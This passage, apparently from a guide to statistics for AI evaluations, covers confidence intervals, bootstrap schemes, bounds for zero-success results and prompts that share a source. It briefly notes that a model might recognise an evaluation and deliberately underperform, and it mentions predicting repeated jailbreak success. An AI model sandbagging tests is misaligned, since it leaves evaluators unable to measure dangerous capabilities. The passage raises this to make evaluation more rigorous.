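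The statistical literature mostly favours resampling whole groups. *Further Ideas* (Davison and Hinkley, 2013), a chapter of their 1997 textbook, extends the bootstrap from a single uniform sample to more complex data. According to Robinson (2013), in a statistics mailing list reply titled *bootstrapping respecting subject level information*, they recommend resampling subjects but not the observations within each subject. Robinson was replying to someone who, for the reason given above, had suggested redrawing both. Ren, Lai and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric bootstrapping for hierarchical data*, proved that resampling the highest level with replacement and leaving everything below it intact is better than resampling at lower levels.

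Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, found that the cluster bootstrap gives a consistent variance estimate, meaning one that approaches the true variance as the data grow, under both of the models they considered. In one of these models, each group has its own randomly drawn level, much as each prompt has its own success rate. Resampling residuals was consistent under only one of the two models. *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling* (2007) compares resampling groups, individuals within groups, and both, and finds that the overall mean and its variance behave as they should under a weighted version of group resampling.

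There is some disagreement about studies with few groups. In *Stratified Bootstrap question*, Hesterberg prefers to resample both clinics and patients in a trial with a small number of clinics, many patients in each, and probably little variation between clinics, partly because the bootstrap underestimates variances in small samples. Resampling both levels also helps in the small table above. The two-stage standard error of 21.0 is closer to the unbiased 21.5 than the 18.6 from resampling whole prompts, because double counting offsets most of the missing factor of 3/4. But the two errors have different causes, so they may not cancel in another table.

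Zhou and colleagues chose the two-stage scheme for a similar reason. They tested it and the other methods in the same simulations that showed the poor coverage of pooled intervals, with 1,000 simulated evaluations for each of three models. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage among the three models.

| Method for a nominal 95% interval | Contains the population score | Contains the fixed-set score |
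|---|---|---|
| (a) Pooled, by formula | 60–72% | nearly 100% |
| (b) Attempts only | 11–46% | 86–91% |
| Corrected fixed-set formula | 12–48% | 91–95% |
| (c) Whole prompts | 93.5–94.8% | 100% |
| (d) Two-stage | 94.9–95.6% | 100% |
| Formula from √(V/n) | 92.7–94.9% | 100% |

The last three methods all have close to 95% coverage for the population score. The simulation has an error of about 0.7 points, so it gives little reason to prefer one of them. The two-stage intervals were 0.3% to 4.8% too wide according to the double-counting argument, and Zhou and colleagues say this roughly offsets the slight narrowness of the ordinary bootstrap with 99 problems. That works on their data because ρ is high. For general use, resampling whole prompts seems the better default, since its only systematic error in the variance is the known factor (n − 1)/n.

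Some AI safety researchers already follow this rule. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely. Most of its intervals come from 10,000 resamples of clusters, and none come from resampling individual rows. For some results, the researchers had kept only an overall rate from 670 generations, so they could not resample clusters and instead computed an interval as if they had 52 observations, one per prompt. This amounts to assuming ρ = 1 and makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as one based on 670 independent observations. It is a sensible fallback when a published score and a prompt count are available but per-prompt results are not.

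### From replicates to an interval

After generating the replicates, the analyst has to turn them into an interval. *Bootstrap Methods and their Application* (Davison, 2021) describes several ways to do this. Let L and U be the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the replicates.

- The percentile interval runs from L to U.
- The basic interval runs from 2s − U to 2s − L. It assumes that replicates differ from the observed score in the way that observed scores differ from the true one, so a long upper tail in the replicates extends the interval downward.
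- The studentised interval also recomputes the standard error in every replicate. For each replicate score s* with standard error SE*, the analyst computes z* = (s* − s)/SE*. The interval runs from s minus the 97.5th percentile of z* times the original standard error to s minus the 2.5th percentile times the same standard error.
- The BCa interval ("bias-corrected and accelerated") is a percentile interval with adjusted percentiles. Each is Φ(w + (w + z)/(1 − a(w + z))), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper.

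In the BCa formula, w is the standard normal quantile for the fraction of replicates at or below s, and is zero if s is their median. The acceleration a measures skewness. For an average of shares, it is Σd³/(6(Σd²)^(3/2)), where d is a prompt's share minus the score. If both w and a are zero, the percentiles are the usual 2.5 and 97.5. They would be about 2.7 and 97.7 in the running example, where the model always solves 24 prompts, never solves 44 and has an even chance of solving each of the other 32.

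The choice of interval matters little in that example. All four methods agree to within about half a point at each end, because the average of 100 shares already follows a bell curve closely. They differ more when the data are skewed, the sample is small, or the statistic is not an average. Davison reports error rates from 10,000 simulated datasets in which the task was to estimate a ratio from two samples of skewed data. Adding the errors at both ends gives the following coverage for 95% intervals:

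| Method | Two samples of 10 | Two samples of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 87.0% | 91.3% |
| Basic | 81.4% | 87.4% |
| Percentile | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| BCa | 90.7% | 93.2% |
| Studentised | 93.9% | 94.7% |

Studentised intervals did best, but a replicate with a very small standard error produces an extreme z*, which can stretch the interval. If all the shares in a replicate are equal, its standard error is zero. The method also needs a standard error for every replicate. For an average, this is again √(V/n), but a more complicated statistic may require a second bootstrap inside each replicate. With 1,000 replicates and 50 inner replicates for each, that takes 51,000 resamples.

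Basic and studentised intervals can also include impossible values. A correlation cannot exceed 1, but in one of Davison's examples, where the correlation among 37 people was 0.51, the basic interval extended to 1.04 and the studentised interval to 1.21. Percentile and BCa intervals for a score always stay between 0% and 100% because every replicate does. For an ordinary average over 100 prompts, the percentile interval is adequate and the easiest to explain.

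### How many replicates

Davison recommends at least 200 replicates for estimating a variance and at least 1,000 for the percentiles that a 95% interval needs, and notes that 5,000 or more are now often feasible. The standard error from 200 replicates has a simulation error of about 5%. The ends of a percentile interval need more because only a few replicates fall in the tails. With R replicates, each end has a simulation error of about 2.7/√R standard errors. In the running example, that is about 0.3 points with 1,000 replicates and 0.1 with 10,000. If an end of the interval lies within a few tenths of a point of the threshold, the verdict from 1,000 replicates could change between runs.

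Extra replicates reduce only this simulation error. Davison separates it from the statistical error, which arises because the observed sample differs from the population it came from. For the small table, the simulation error can be zero, because the analyst can list all 4⁴ = 256 equally likely ways to draw four prompts with replacement. One of them gives no successes, four give one success and ten give two. The 2.5th percentile is therefore 2/12 and, by symmetry, the 97.5th is 10/12, for an exact interval of 16.7% to 83.3%. A million random replicates would only reproduce that list and would add no information about prompts outside the table. In the same way, more replicates would not reduce the running example's half-width of 8.0 points.

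### Whether to use a bootstrap at all

For a simple average, the bootstrap approximates a standard error that the analyst can calculate exactly. With unlimited replicates, resampling whole prompts gives √(V/n) times √((n − 1)/n), so the formula √(V/n) is faster and slightly more accurate. Miller would keep the bootstrap for complicated designs, but observes that it is also commonly used for the standard error of an average, and cites OpenAI's Evals software as an example. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, has a built-in function that applies the formula.

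In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the formula and the whole-prompt bootstrap had almost the same coverage, which supports Miller on this point. A bootstrap also doesn't protect against the most serious mistake, which is pooling the attempts. Resampling pooled attempts gives an interval just as narrow as applying the formula to them.

The bootstrap is useful for statistics that have no simple variance formula, such as the intraclass correlation, ρ. Zhou and colleagues resampled problems together with their five attempts and recomputed ρ in every replicate. They estimated ρ at 0.78 for GPT-4.1 (interval 0.68 to 0.86) and 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash (interval 0.44 to 0.71). An evaluator deciding whether more attempts are worthwhile needs the interval as well as the estimate. The bootstrap can also be used for a model's rank among several models and for pass@k, the chance of at least one success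 in k attempts.

Resampling at the wrong level distorts ρ more than it distorts the average. If the analyst redraws attempts as well as prompts, the attempt noise in each observed share is counted as a real difference between prompts. Resampling whole prompts avoids this. With the running example's variances and two attempts per prompt, redrawing attempts would give replicates with σ_b² at 0.20 and σ_w² at 0.04, centred on ρ ≈ 0.83 when the true value is 0.67. With ten attempts, the error is smaller and the replicates would centre on about 0.70.

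Davison warns that the bootstrap can fail for the smallest or largest value in a sample. Suppose evaluators want to report the hardest task that a model solved, measured by how long the task takes a person. No replicate can contain a harder solved task than the original data do. With 100 prompts, about 63% of the replicates contain that same hardest task and so return the same answer. The resulting interval is almost useless for estimating how hard a task the model might solve in a new set. The bootstrap works better for medians in theory, but in practice the results depend heavily on a few values near the middle.

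### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models attempt the same prompts, the bootstrap should keep each prompt's results for both models together. One replicate of the paired bootstrap takes three steps:

1. Draw n prompts with replacement, once for both models.
2. Average each model's shares over the drawn prompts.
3. Subtract one average from the other.

The spread of these differences across replicates gives the interval. This is equivalent to taking the difference between the two models' shares on each prompt and resampling those n differences. Drawing prompts separately for each model could give one model an easy set and the other a hard set in the same replicate, which could not have happened in the real evaluation.

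For a difference between averages, a formula again does the same job. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' shares across prompts. Suppose a second model in the running example has the same standard error of 4.1 points and scores 46%, six points more than the first. Separate prompt draws would give a half-width of 11.4 points for the difference. With r = 0.5, pairing reduces this to 8.0 points, and with r = 0.75 to 5.7, which is just enough to separate the two models. Miller calls the reduction "free", since it needs no additional data, and recommends publishing the correlation next to the two scores.

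A paired comparison can detect a difference between two models even when their separate intervals overlap. In Zhou and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.6%. Their intervals were each roughly 18 points wide, so they overlapped heavily. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had the higher score in 97.9% of the paired replicates, enough to count as a difference at the 95% level.

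The bootstrap could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking, and GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini in only 57% of replicates. Because all 16 models shared the same prompt draws, Zhou and colleagues could also rank them in every replicate and get intervals for the ranks, which no simple formula provides. The top scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first in 57% of replicates, and its interval ran from first to third place.

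These comparisons used the two-stage scheme, which tends to overstate uncertainty more for paired differences than for single scores, because attempt noise usually makes up more of a difference's variance. The effect was small in Zhou and colleagues' data, where resampling only whole prompts resolved three or four adjacent pairs, depending on the random seed, compared with three in their main analysis. It could be much larger in other data. For the typical difference in Wang's SWE-bench Verified results, two-stage resampling with five attempts per problem would make the interval about a third too wide.

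## Few prompts, and few or no successes

The formula √(V/n) and the whole-prompt bootstrap both work well with 100 prompts and a score of 40%. But many dangerous-capability tests have only a few dozen prompts or a score near 0%. In these cases, both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow, and if every attempt fails, the interval has zero width.

### Why the usual intervals fail

Suppose a model always solves 2% of the prompts in a population and never solves the rest. About 13% of random 100-prompt sets contain no solvable prompt, since 0.98^100 = 0.133. In those sets the score is 0%, V is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap gives the same result, because every resample contains only failures. More attempts per prompt would not help, because the model can't solve any prompt in the set. Across all sets, nominal 95% intervals from the formula contain the true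 2% only about 87% of the time. If the model always solved 40% of the population instead, the intervals would contain the true 40% in 94.8% of sets.

The zero-width interval is an extreme case of a more general problem. When a set happens to contain too few solvable prompts, both the score and its estimated standard error are too low. The interval is therefore narrowest when the score is furthest below the true value, and its upper end can fall below that value too. Underestimating a capability is the dangerous error in an evaluation meant to show that a model lacks it.

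Normal intervals can also include impossible values. With 3 successes on 20 prompts and one attempt at each, the interval runs from −0.6% to 30.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both impossible values and zero-width intervals in real results. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which normal intervals are based.) Their examples include a 20-question test in which agents spell words using 26 tools, one for each letter, and a 15-question mathematics competition, where some bootstrap intervals also collapsed to zero width.

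### Coverage in simulated small evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals miss the true score. They drew 100 true scores evenly from 0% to 100%. For each score, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 evaluations with one attempt per question. They repeated this with five random seeds. Each bootstrap interval used 10,000 resamples.

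With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Coverage was worse in smaller evaluations, and bootstrap intervals also contained the true score too rarely. Coverage stayed close to the nominal level, even in small evaluations, for Wilson intervals and for Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the possible true scores before any data, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, x successes on n questions give a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

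The 92.5% is an average over all true scores, including those near 0% and 100%, where the normal interval does worst, so it is compatible with the nearly correct coverage at 40%. The simulation also slightly favours the Bayesian method, because it draws the true scores from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the scores from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide in small evaluations, but the problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

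Their simulation of grouped questions is more relevant to repeated attempts. They meant it to model several questions about one passage of text, which have the same structure as several attempts at one prompt. Each group had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall score. The amount of variation between groups was also random, with a median intraclass correlation ρ of 0.59, similar to the values that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems.

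Neither the ordinary normal interval nor the one with clustered standard errors reached its nominal coverage with little data. When every prompt gets the same number of attempts, the clustered standard error differs from √(V/n) only by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), so this result applies to the formula recommended above. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. Its coverage stayed close to nominal when the overall scores came from a different distribution than it assumed. But the group success rates always followed a beta distribution, as the model assumed, and success rates on real prompts may not.

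### Intervals that use the per-prompt results

The smallest change to the usual method is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which allows for the error in estimating V. The multiplier is 2.26 for 10 prompts, 2.09 for 20, 2.05 for 30 and 1.98 for 100. With the running example's variances but only 20 prompts, the larger multiplier increases the half-width from 18.0 points to 19.2.

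A t interval is reasonable for a few dozen prompts and a middling score. It still has zero width when all the shares are equal, and it can extend below 0% or above 100%. For the four-prompt bootstrap table, where the multiplier is 3.18, it runs from −18% to 118%. The theory behind it also assumes that the estimated variance is independent of the score, which is false for success-or-failure results.

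The Wilson interval corrects the fault that makes normal intervals too short near 0%. It considers every possible true score and computes the standard error that this score would imply. It then keeps the ones that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed score. For s successes per attempt in N independent attempts, this gives

(s + 1.92/N ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/N + 0.96/N²)) / (1 + 3.84/N).

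The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a standard error. It excludes any true score that would give a result at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a result at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true score at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval.

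Both formulas assume independent results. For repeated attempts, an analyst can set N to the effective sample size, which discounts the correlation between attempts at the same prompt and is 143 in the running example. The Wilson interval is then 32.3% to 48.2%, almost the same as the normal interval. The choice matters more at low scores. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, a score of 2%, and ρ is still 2/3:

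| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal, from √(V/n) | −0.3% to 4.3% |
| Wilson, effective sample size 143 | 0.7% to 5.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson, effective sample size 143 | 0.4% to 5.9% |
| Wilson, assuming ρ = 1 (sample size 100) | 0.5% to 7.0% |

With a threshold of 5%, the normal interval would rule out the capability and the other three would not.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, advises against the third method. The Clopper-Pearson interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually neither whole nor a count of trials. Software can still evaluate the formula with fractions, but the interval is no longer guaranteed to have at least 95% coverage. Using an effective sample size in the Wilson formula is also an approximation, but the Wilson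 interval doesn't guarantee that coverage even for independent trials.

The effective sample size depends on ρ, which evaluators must estimate. Twenty successes may come from only two or three prompts, which give a very rough estimate of ρ. Assuming ρ = 1 avoids the estimate but widens the interval.

### Models of how prompts differ

The beta-binomial model assumes that per-prompt success rates follow a Beta(cs, c(1 − s)) distribution, where s is the population score and c measures how similar those rates are. The intraclass correlation is then ρ = 1/(c + 1). The model gives the probability of each possible number of successes in m attempts, so the analyst can fit s and c to the observed counts. An interval for s contains the values that remain plausible after allowing for uncertainty about c.

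The assumed shape of the distribution matters for predictions about rare successes. A beta distribution with the running example's score and ρ has c = 0.5. It predicts about 37 prompts with no success in ten attempts and 19 with ten successes, whereas the example has about 44 and 24. The two distributions have the same average and the same two variances, so they give nearly the same interval for a score of 40%, but they differ in how many prompts the model can never solve.

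Bowyer and colleagues fit this model with a short Bayesian procedure:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of values for the overall score and c from their priors.
2. Weight each pair by the probability of the observed counts under that pair.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to their weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled scores.

The slowest of their Bayesian calculations took about 200 milliseconds, so computing cost is no reason to avoid the method.

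The model is hierarchical because it fits one distribution of success rates to all the prompts and uses that distribution to help estimate each prompt's rate. In the running example, a prompt with no successes in ten attempts would get an estimated success rate of 1.9% instead of 0%, and a prompt with ten successes would get 97.1% instead of 100%.

A Bayesian method that treats each prompt separately can greatly overestimate the score when successes are rare. In *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues give exact formulas for estimating the fixed-set score from repeated attempts, with a uniform prior on each prompt's success rate. The method works well for ranking models, because its estimates put them in the same order as their ordinary averages. But the priors pull every score toward 50%. If all 10 attempts at each of 100 prompts failed, the estimated score would be 8.3%, with a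 95% interval from about 6.8% to 9.8%. To compare the score with a fixed threshold, the analyst would have to undo this shift. The paper gives the factor for converting its standard deviation into one for the plain average.

Mixed models are another hierarchical approach. A common version sets the log-odds of success equal to the language model's ability minus the prompt's difficulty, and assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) fits generalized linear mixed models to simulated data and to results from 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

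The mixed models gave scores close to the plain averages but narrower intervals for the population score. According to NIST, they do this "when well specified", and the extra precision depends on additional assumptions. NIST also considers the plain average with its usual standard error valid for the population score. Analysts can check some of the mixed models' assumptions against the data, which may also reveal problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the difficulty levels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

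Mixed-effects models also separate the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. The language models tested averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. On the tables task, success rates differed more between questions, and repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results. Repeating attempts would therefore help less on that task than on the arguments task.

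The UK AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a general hierarchical Bayesian framework, for evaluations with levels beyond prompts and attempts (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). For example, attempts may be nested within tasks, and tasks within subject areas. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that testing the most advanced systems is expensive, which limits how much data evaluators can collect. The Institute links the need for such methods to the move from question-and-answer tests to more complex tests of agents.

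A hierarchical model of this kind assumes a distribution at each level, and a Bayesian version adds a prior for each distribution's average and spread. The estimate for a subject area with only five tasks can then use data from the other areas, and its interval includes the uncertainty about how much the areas differ. The model helps most when data are scarce, but its assumptions also affect the result most in that case. An evaluator comparing a score with a danger threshold should therefore check whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors.

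There is still little evidence on how well these intervals work for repeated attempts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats package for small evaluations, states that it does not yet report validation of its repeated-run intervals.

### When every attempt fails

In the simplest case, a model makes N independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%:

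1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For large N, this is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a one-sided 95% bound; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/N.

Treating the running example's 1,000 attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.30% if all of them failed. For the population score this is too low, because a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. A valid bound has to hold for any pattern of per-prompt success rates. The proof takes four steps:

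1. A prompt with success rate p produces m failures with probability (1 − p)^m. This is at most 1 − p, because 1 − p lies between 0 and 1.
2. Averaged over the population, the probability that a random prompt produces m failures is therefore at most 1 − s, where s is the population score.
3. The n prompts are independent draws, so all nm attempts fail with probability at most (1 − s)^n.
4. If s is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), this probability is below 5%.

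So the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, however many attempts the evaluators made. With 100 prompts it is 2.95%.

No smaller bound is safe without further assumptions. Suppose the model always solves a share s of the prompts and never solves the rest. The inequalities in the proof then become equalities, and all 1,000 attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^100. This probability would be the same with a million attempts per prompt. If s is just under 2.95%, all the attempts fail slightly more than 5% of the time, so an evaluator who reported a bound below s would be wrong too often.

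The 0.30% bound is correct for the fixed-set score, however success rates vary across the 100 prompts. For a given average rate, the probability that every attempt fails is highest when all the prompts have the same rate. That highest probability is (1 − s)^1,000, where s is now the fixed-set score, and it gives the 0.30% bound. The extra attempts show that the model rarely succeeds on these prompts, but they give no information about prompts that the evaluators did not draw.

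A table of failures also gives no estimate of ρ, because both estimated variances are zero and the estimate would be 0 divided by 0. All 1,000 attempts would fail about 5% of the time if the model had a 0.30% chance on every prompt, and also about 5% of the time if it always solved 2.95% of prompts and never solved the rest. The results therefore support both explanations equally well, although the model's score would be about ten times higher under the second.

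Evaluators could assume a value of ρ, perhaps from an easier test of the same model. Under the beta-binomial model, the upper bounds for 100 prompts and 10 attempts would be:

| Assumed ρ | Upper 95% bound on the population score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2.95% |

The bound depends on more than ρ. Suppose the model has about a two-thirds chance of success on a few prompts and no chance on the others. This also gives ρ = 2/3, but the bound would be 2.0% instead of 1.4%. Putting the effective sample size of 143 into the rule of three gives 2.1%. A hierarchical Bayesian model with a uniform prior on the score would give a bound between 0.30% and 2.92%, depending on the prior for ρ. The standard maximum-likelihood fit of a mixed model fails because the estimated log-odds of success go to minus infinity.

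The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to rule out a given rate. Ruling out a rate of 1% requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07, or 299 prompts with no successes. An evaluator who counted attempts as independent might run 30 prompts ten times each and claim the same result, but the valid upper bound from those 30 prompts is 9.5%.

The method still works if the model has one success. The share of prompts that a model solves at least once is never lower than its average success rate, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on the score. If the model solves one of 100 prompts at least once, the exact binomial upper bound is 4.7%. Ruling out a score of 1% with one solved prompt takes 473 prompts, compared with 299 if the model solves none.

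### What a clean result proves

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The analysis is about harmful outputs, but the same mathematics applies to successful attempts at a dangerous task. Kaur takes two possible rates, one half the other, and divides the probability of a clean result under the higher rate by its probability under the lower one.

A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, is strong evidence about common behaviour but almost no evidence about rare behaviour. Its probability is 0.5% if the harm rate is 1% and 7.4% if the harm rate is 0.5%, so it shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. For harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities are 59% and 77%, and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3.

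| Standard for a clean result | Prompts needed, rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Has a probability below 5% at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shifts the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shifts the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The preprint claims that a clean result, with no harmful outputs, can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. At a rate of 1%, evaluators would expect about five harmful outputs from 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the lower rate, and seeing none favours it more strongly. For very rare harms, however, a single failure favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

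Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumed. The calculations also depend on two conditions that no sample size can guarantee. The test prompts must resemble the situations that matter after release, and the test must be able to bring out the capability when it exists. Kaur proposes checking the second condition on a reference model known to have the capability. If the test usually misses the capability in that model, failing to find it in a new model is weak evidence that it is absent. The check may still overstate the test's value if the new model recognises the evaluation and deliberately performs worse.

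Repeated attempts can make a low count harder to interpret, as in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. By Kaur's account, the company used 328 held-out prompts and collected five responses to each, for a total of 1,640. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. According to the card, the prompt in one of these cases had disrupted the model in about half of its responses.

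Kaur's exact interval for the share of prompts flagged (4 of 328) is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, so the share of harmful responses is closer to what they would experience, but it can't be calculated from the published count. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts account for between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

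Under the same assumption, a valid 95% interval for the population's average rate of harm per response runs from 0.07% to 3.09%. That rate cannot exceed the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in five samples, and it cannot be less than a fifth of that share. Anthropic could have narrowed the interval by publishing the number of harmful responses to each of the four prompts.

### Extrapolating to behaviour that the test did not show

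To estimate the rate of events too rare to appear in the test, some methods assume a mathematical shape for the part of the distribution that the evaluators have not observed.

One approach fits a beta-binomial model to the results of a few attempts per prompt and predicts how often the evaluated model would succeed at least once in many more attempts. Luca Zhou's *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes work by Feng and colleagues that uses this approach to predict the success of repeated jailbreak attempts. The prediction relies on the beta shape holding for success rates close to zero, where a few attempts reveal very little. In the running example, the fitted beta distribution predicts that about 15% of prompts would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts each. The true figure is 44%, because the model has no chance of solving those prompts. The fit can also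 overestimate the share of unsolved prompts if it leaves out a small group that the model could solve.

Extreme value theory requires a graded score, such as a toxicity rating. The analyst fits a standard curve to the results above a high cutoff and uses it to describe even more extreme results. If a table records only failures, the analyst has no near misses to fit the curve to.

Graded scores do not guarantee a reliable fit either. Luca Zhou compared a model's toxicity ratings on 2,000 prompts with and without noise added to its inputs. The estimated tail shapes differed by 0.28, and a standard goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference fell to 0.009. Ratings piling up at the top of the scale also made severe toxicity look much more common in the tail than a light-tailed curve would allow. This effect disappeared once the analysis converted the ratings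 to log-odds. Zhou studied whether tail shapes distinguish models rather than how well they predict rare events, but a prediction beyond the observed data would depend on the same unstable estimates.

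## Prompts that share a source

The formulas so far assume that evaluators draw every prompt independently, but test writers rarely work that way. They fill one template with different names and numbers, ask ten questions about one laboratory protocol, or set several tasks in one simulated computer network. A model that misunderstands the protocol will probably get most of the ten questions wrong, so those questions provide less information than ten questions about different protocols would.

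Kaur notes that safety test sets usually come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, and that even a weak correlation within families greatly reduces the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts.

### Three levels of variance

Suppose the n prompts come from J sources with q prompts each, so that n = Jq. The between-prompt variance σ_b² then has two parts. One is σ_S², the variance between the sources' average success rates, and the other is σ_P², the variance between prompts from the same source. The average result for one source has variance σ_S² + σ_P²/q + σ_w²/(qm). If the sources are independent draws, averaging over J of them gives the variance of the population score:

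σ_S²/J + σ_P²/(Jq) + σ_w²/(Jqm).

More attempts reduce only the last term, and more prompts from the same sources reduce the last two. Only more sources reduce all three. (The variance of the fixed-set score is unaffected.)

In the running example, suppose a quarter of the between-prompt variance lies between sources, so σ_S² = 0.04 and σ_P² = 0.12. The half-width for 100 prompts and 10 attempts each then depends on how many sources the prompts come from:

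| Sources × prompts per source | Half-width, in points | Half-width with unlimited prompts from these sources |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| 50 × 2 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 × 5 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| 10 × 10 | 14.2 | 12.4 |

With 20 sources, no number of additional prompts would give the precision of 100 prompts from 100 different sources.

The design effect formula also applies here, with prompts in place of attempts. The correlation between the shares of two prompts from the same source is ρ_S = σ_S²/(σ_b² + σ_w²/m), or 0.04/0.168 = 0.24 in the example. This correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (q − 1)ρ_S, which is 1.95 for five prompts per source. The usual standard error, √(V/n), omits this factor and would give a half-width of about 8 points in every row of the table.

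### The clustered standard error

To correct for shared sources, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. Let d be a prompt's share of successes minus the overall score. The formula adds the products of these deviations for prompts that share a source:

SE² = V/n + (1/n²) × Σ d_i d_j,

where the sum runs over every pair of different prompts from the same source and counts each pair twice. If prompts from the same source tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

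Here is a small example with two questions on each of three protocols:

| Protocol | Shares of successes | Deviations from 50% | Product of the deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 80% | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | 50%, 30% | 0, −0.2 | 0 |
| C | 20%, 20% | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.09 |

The squared deviations add up to 0.56, so V = 0.56/5 = 0.112 and V/n = 0.0187, which gives an ordinary standard error of 13.7 points. The products add up to 0.24, or 0.48 when each pair counts twice, and dividing by 36 gives 0.0133. Adding this to V/n gives 0.032, so the clustered standard error is √0.032, or 17.9 points.

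When every source has the same number of prompts, the analyst can more simply treat each source's average as a single observation. The three averages are 90%, 40% and 20%. Their variance is 0.13, so the standard error is √(0.13/3), or 20.8 points. This is larger than the 17.9 points from the clustered formula, which underestimates the variance when there are few sources. The multiplier from the t distribution should also be based on the number of sources, not the number of prompts.

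Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages of text) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages of text) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

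DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three, which probably explains much of the difference between them. In MGSM, each group is one question translated into ten languages. A standard error ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations, so even a moderate correlation can nearly double the standard error. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 technical report's confidence intervals for reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

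### Concentrating 100 problems on fewer templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether evaluators can predict this loss of precision before they run an evaluation. One part of the study used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from 250 templates, which derive from 100 original questions. Qiu used 20 variants per template and had a small mathematics model attempt each variant 64 times.

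Qiu then simulated evaluations of 100 problems with 16 attempts each, drawing 1,000 sets for each design. The designs differed only in the number of templates, and all had the same mix of three difficulty levels. Coverage here refers to the score over the whole pool of problems.

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
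|---|---|---|---|
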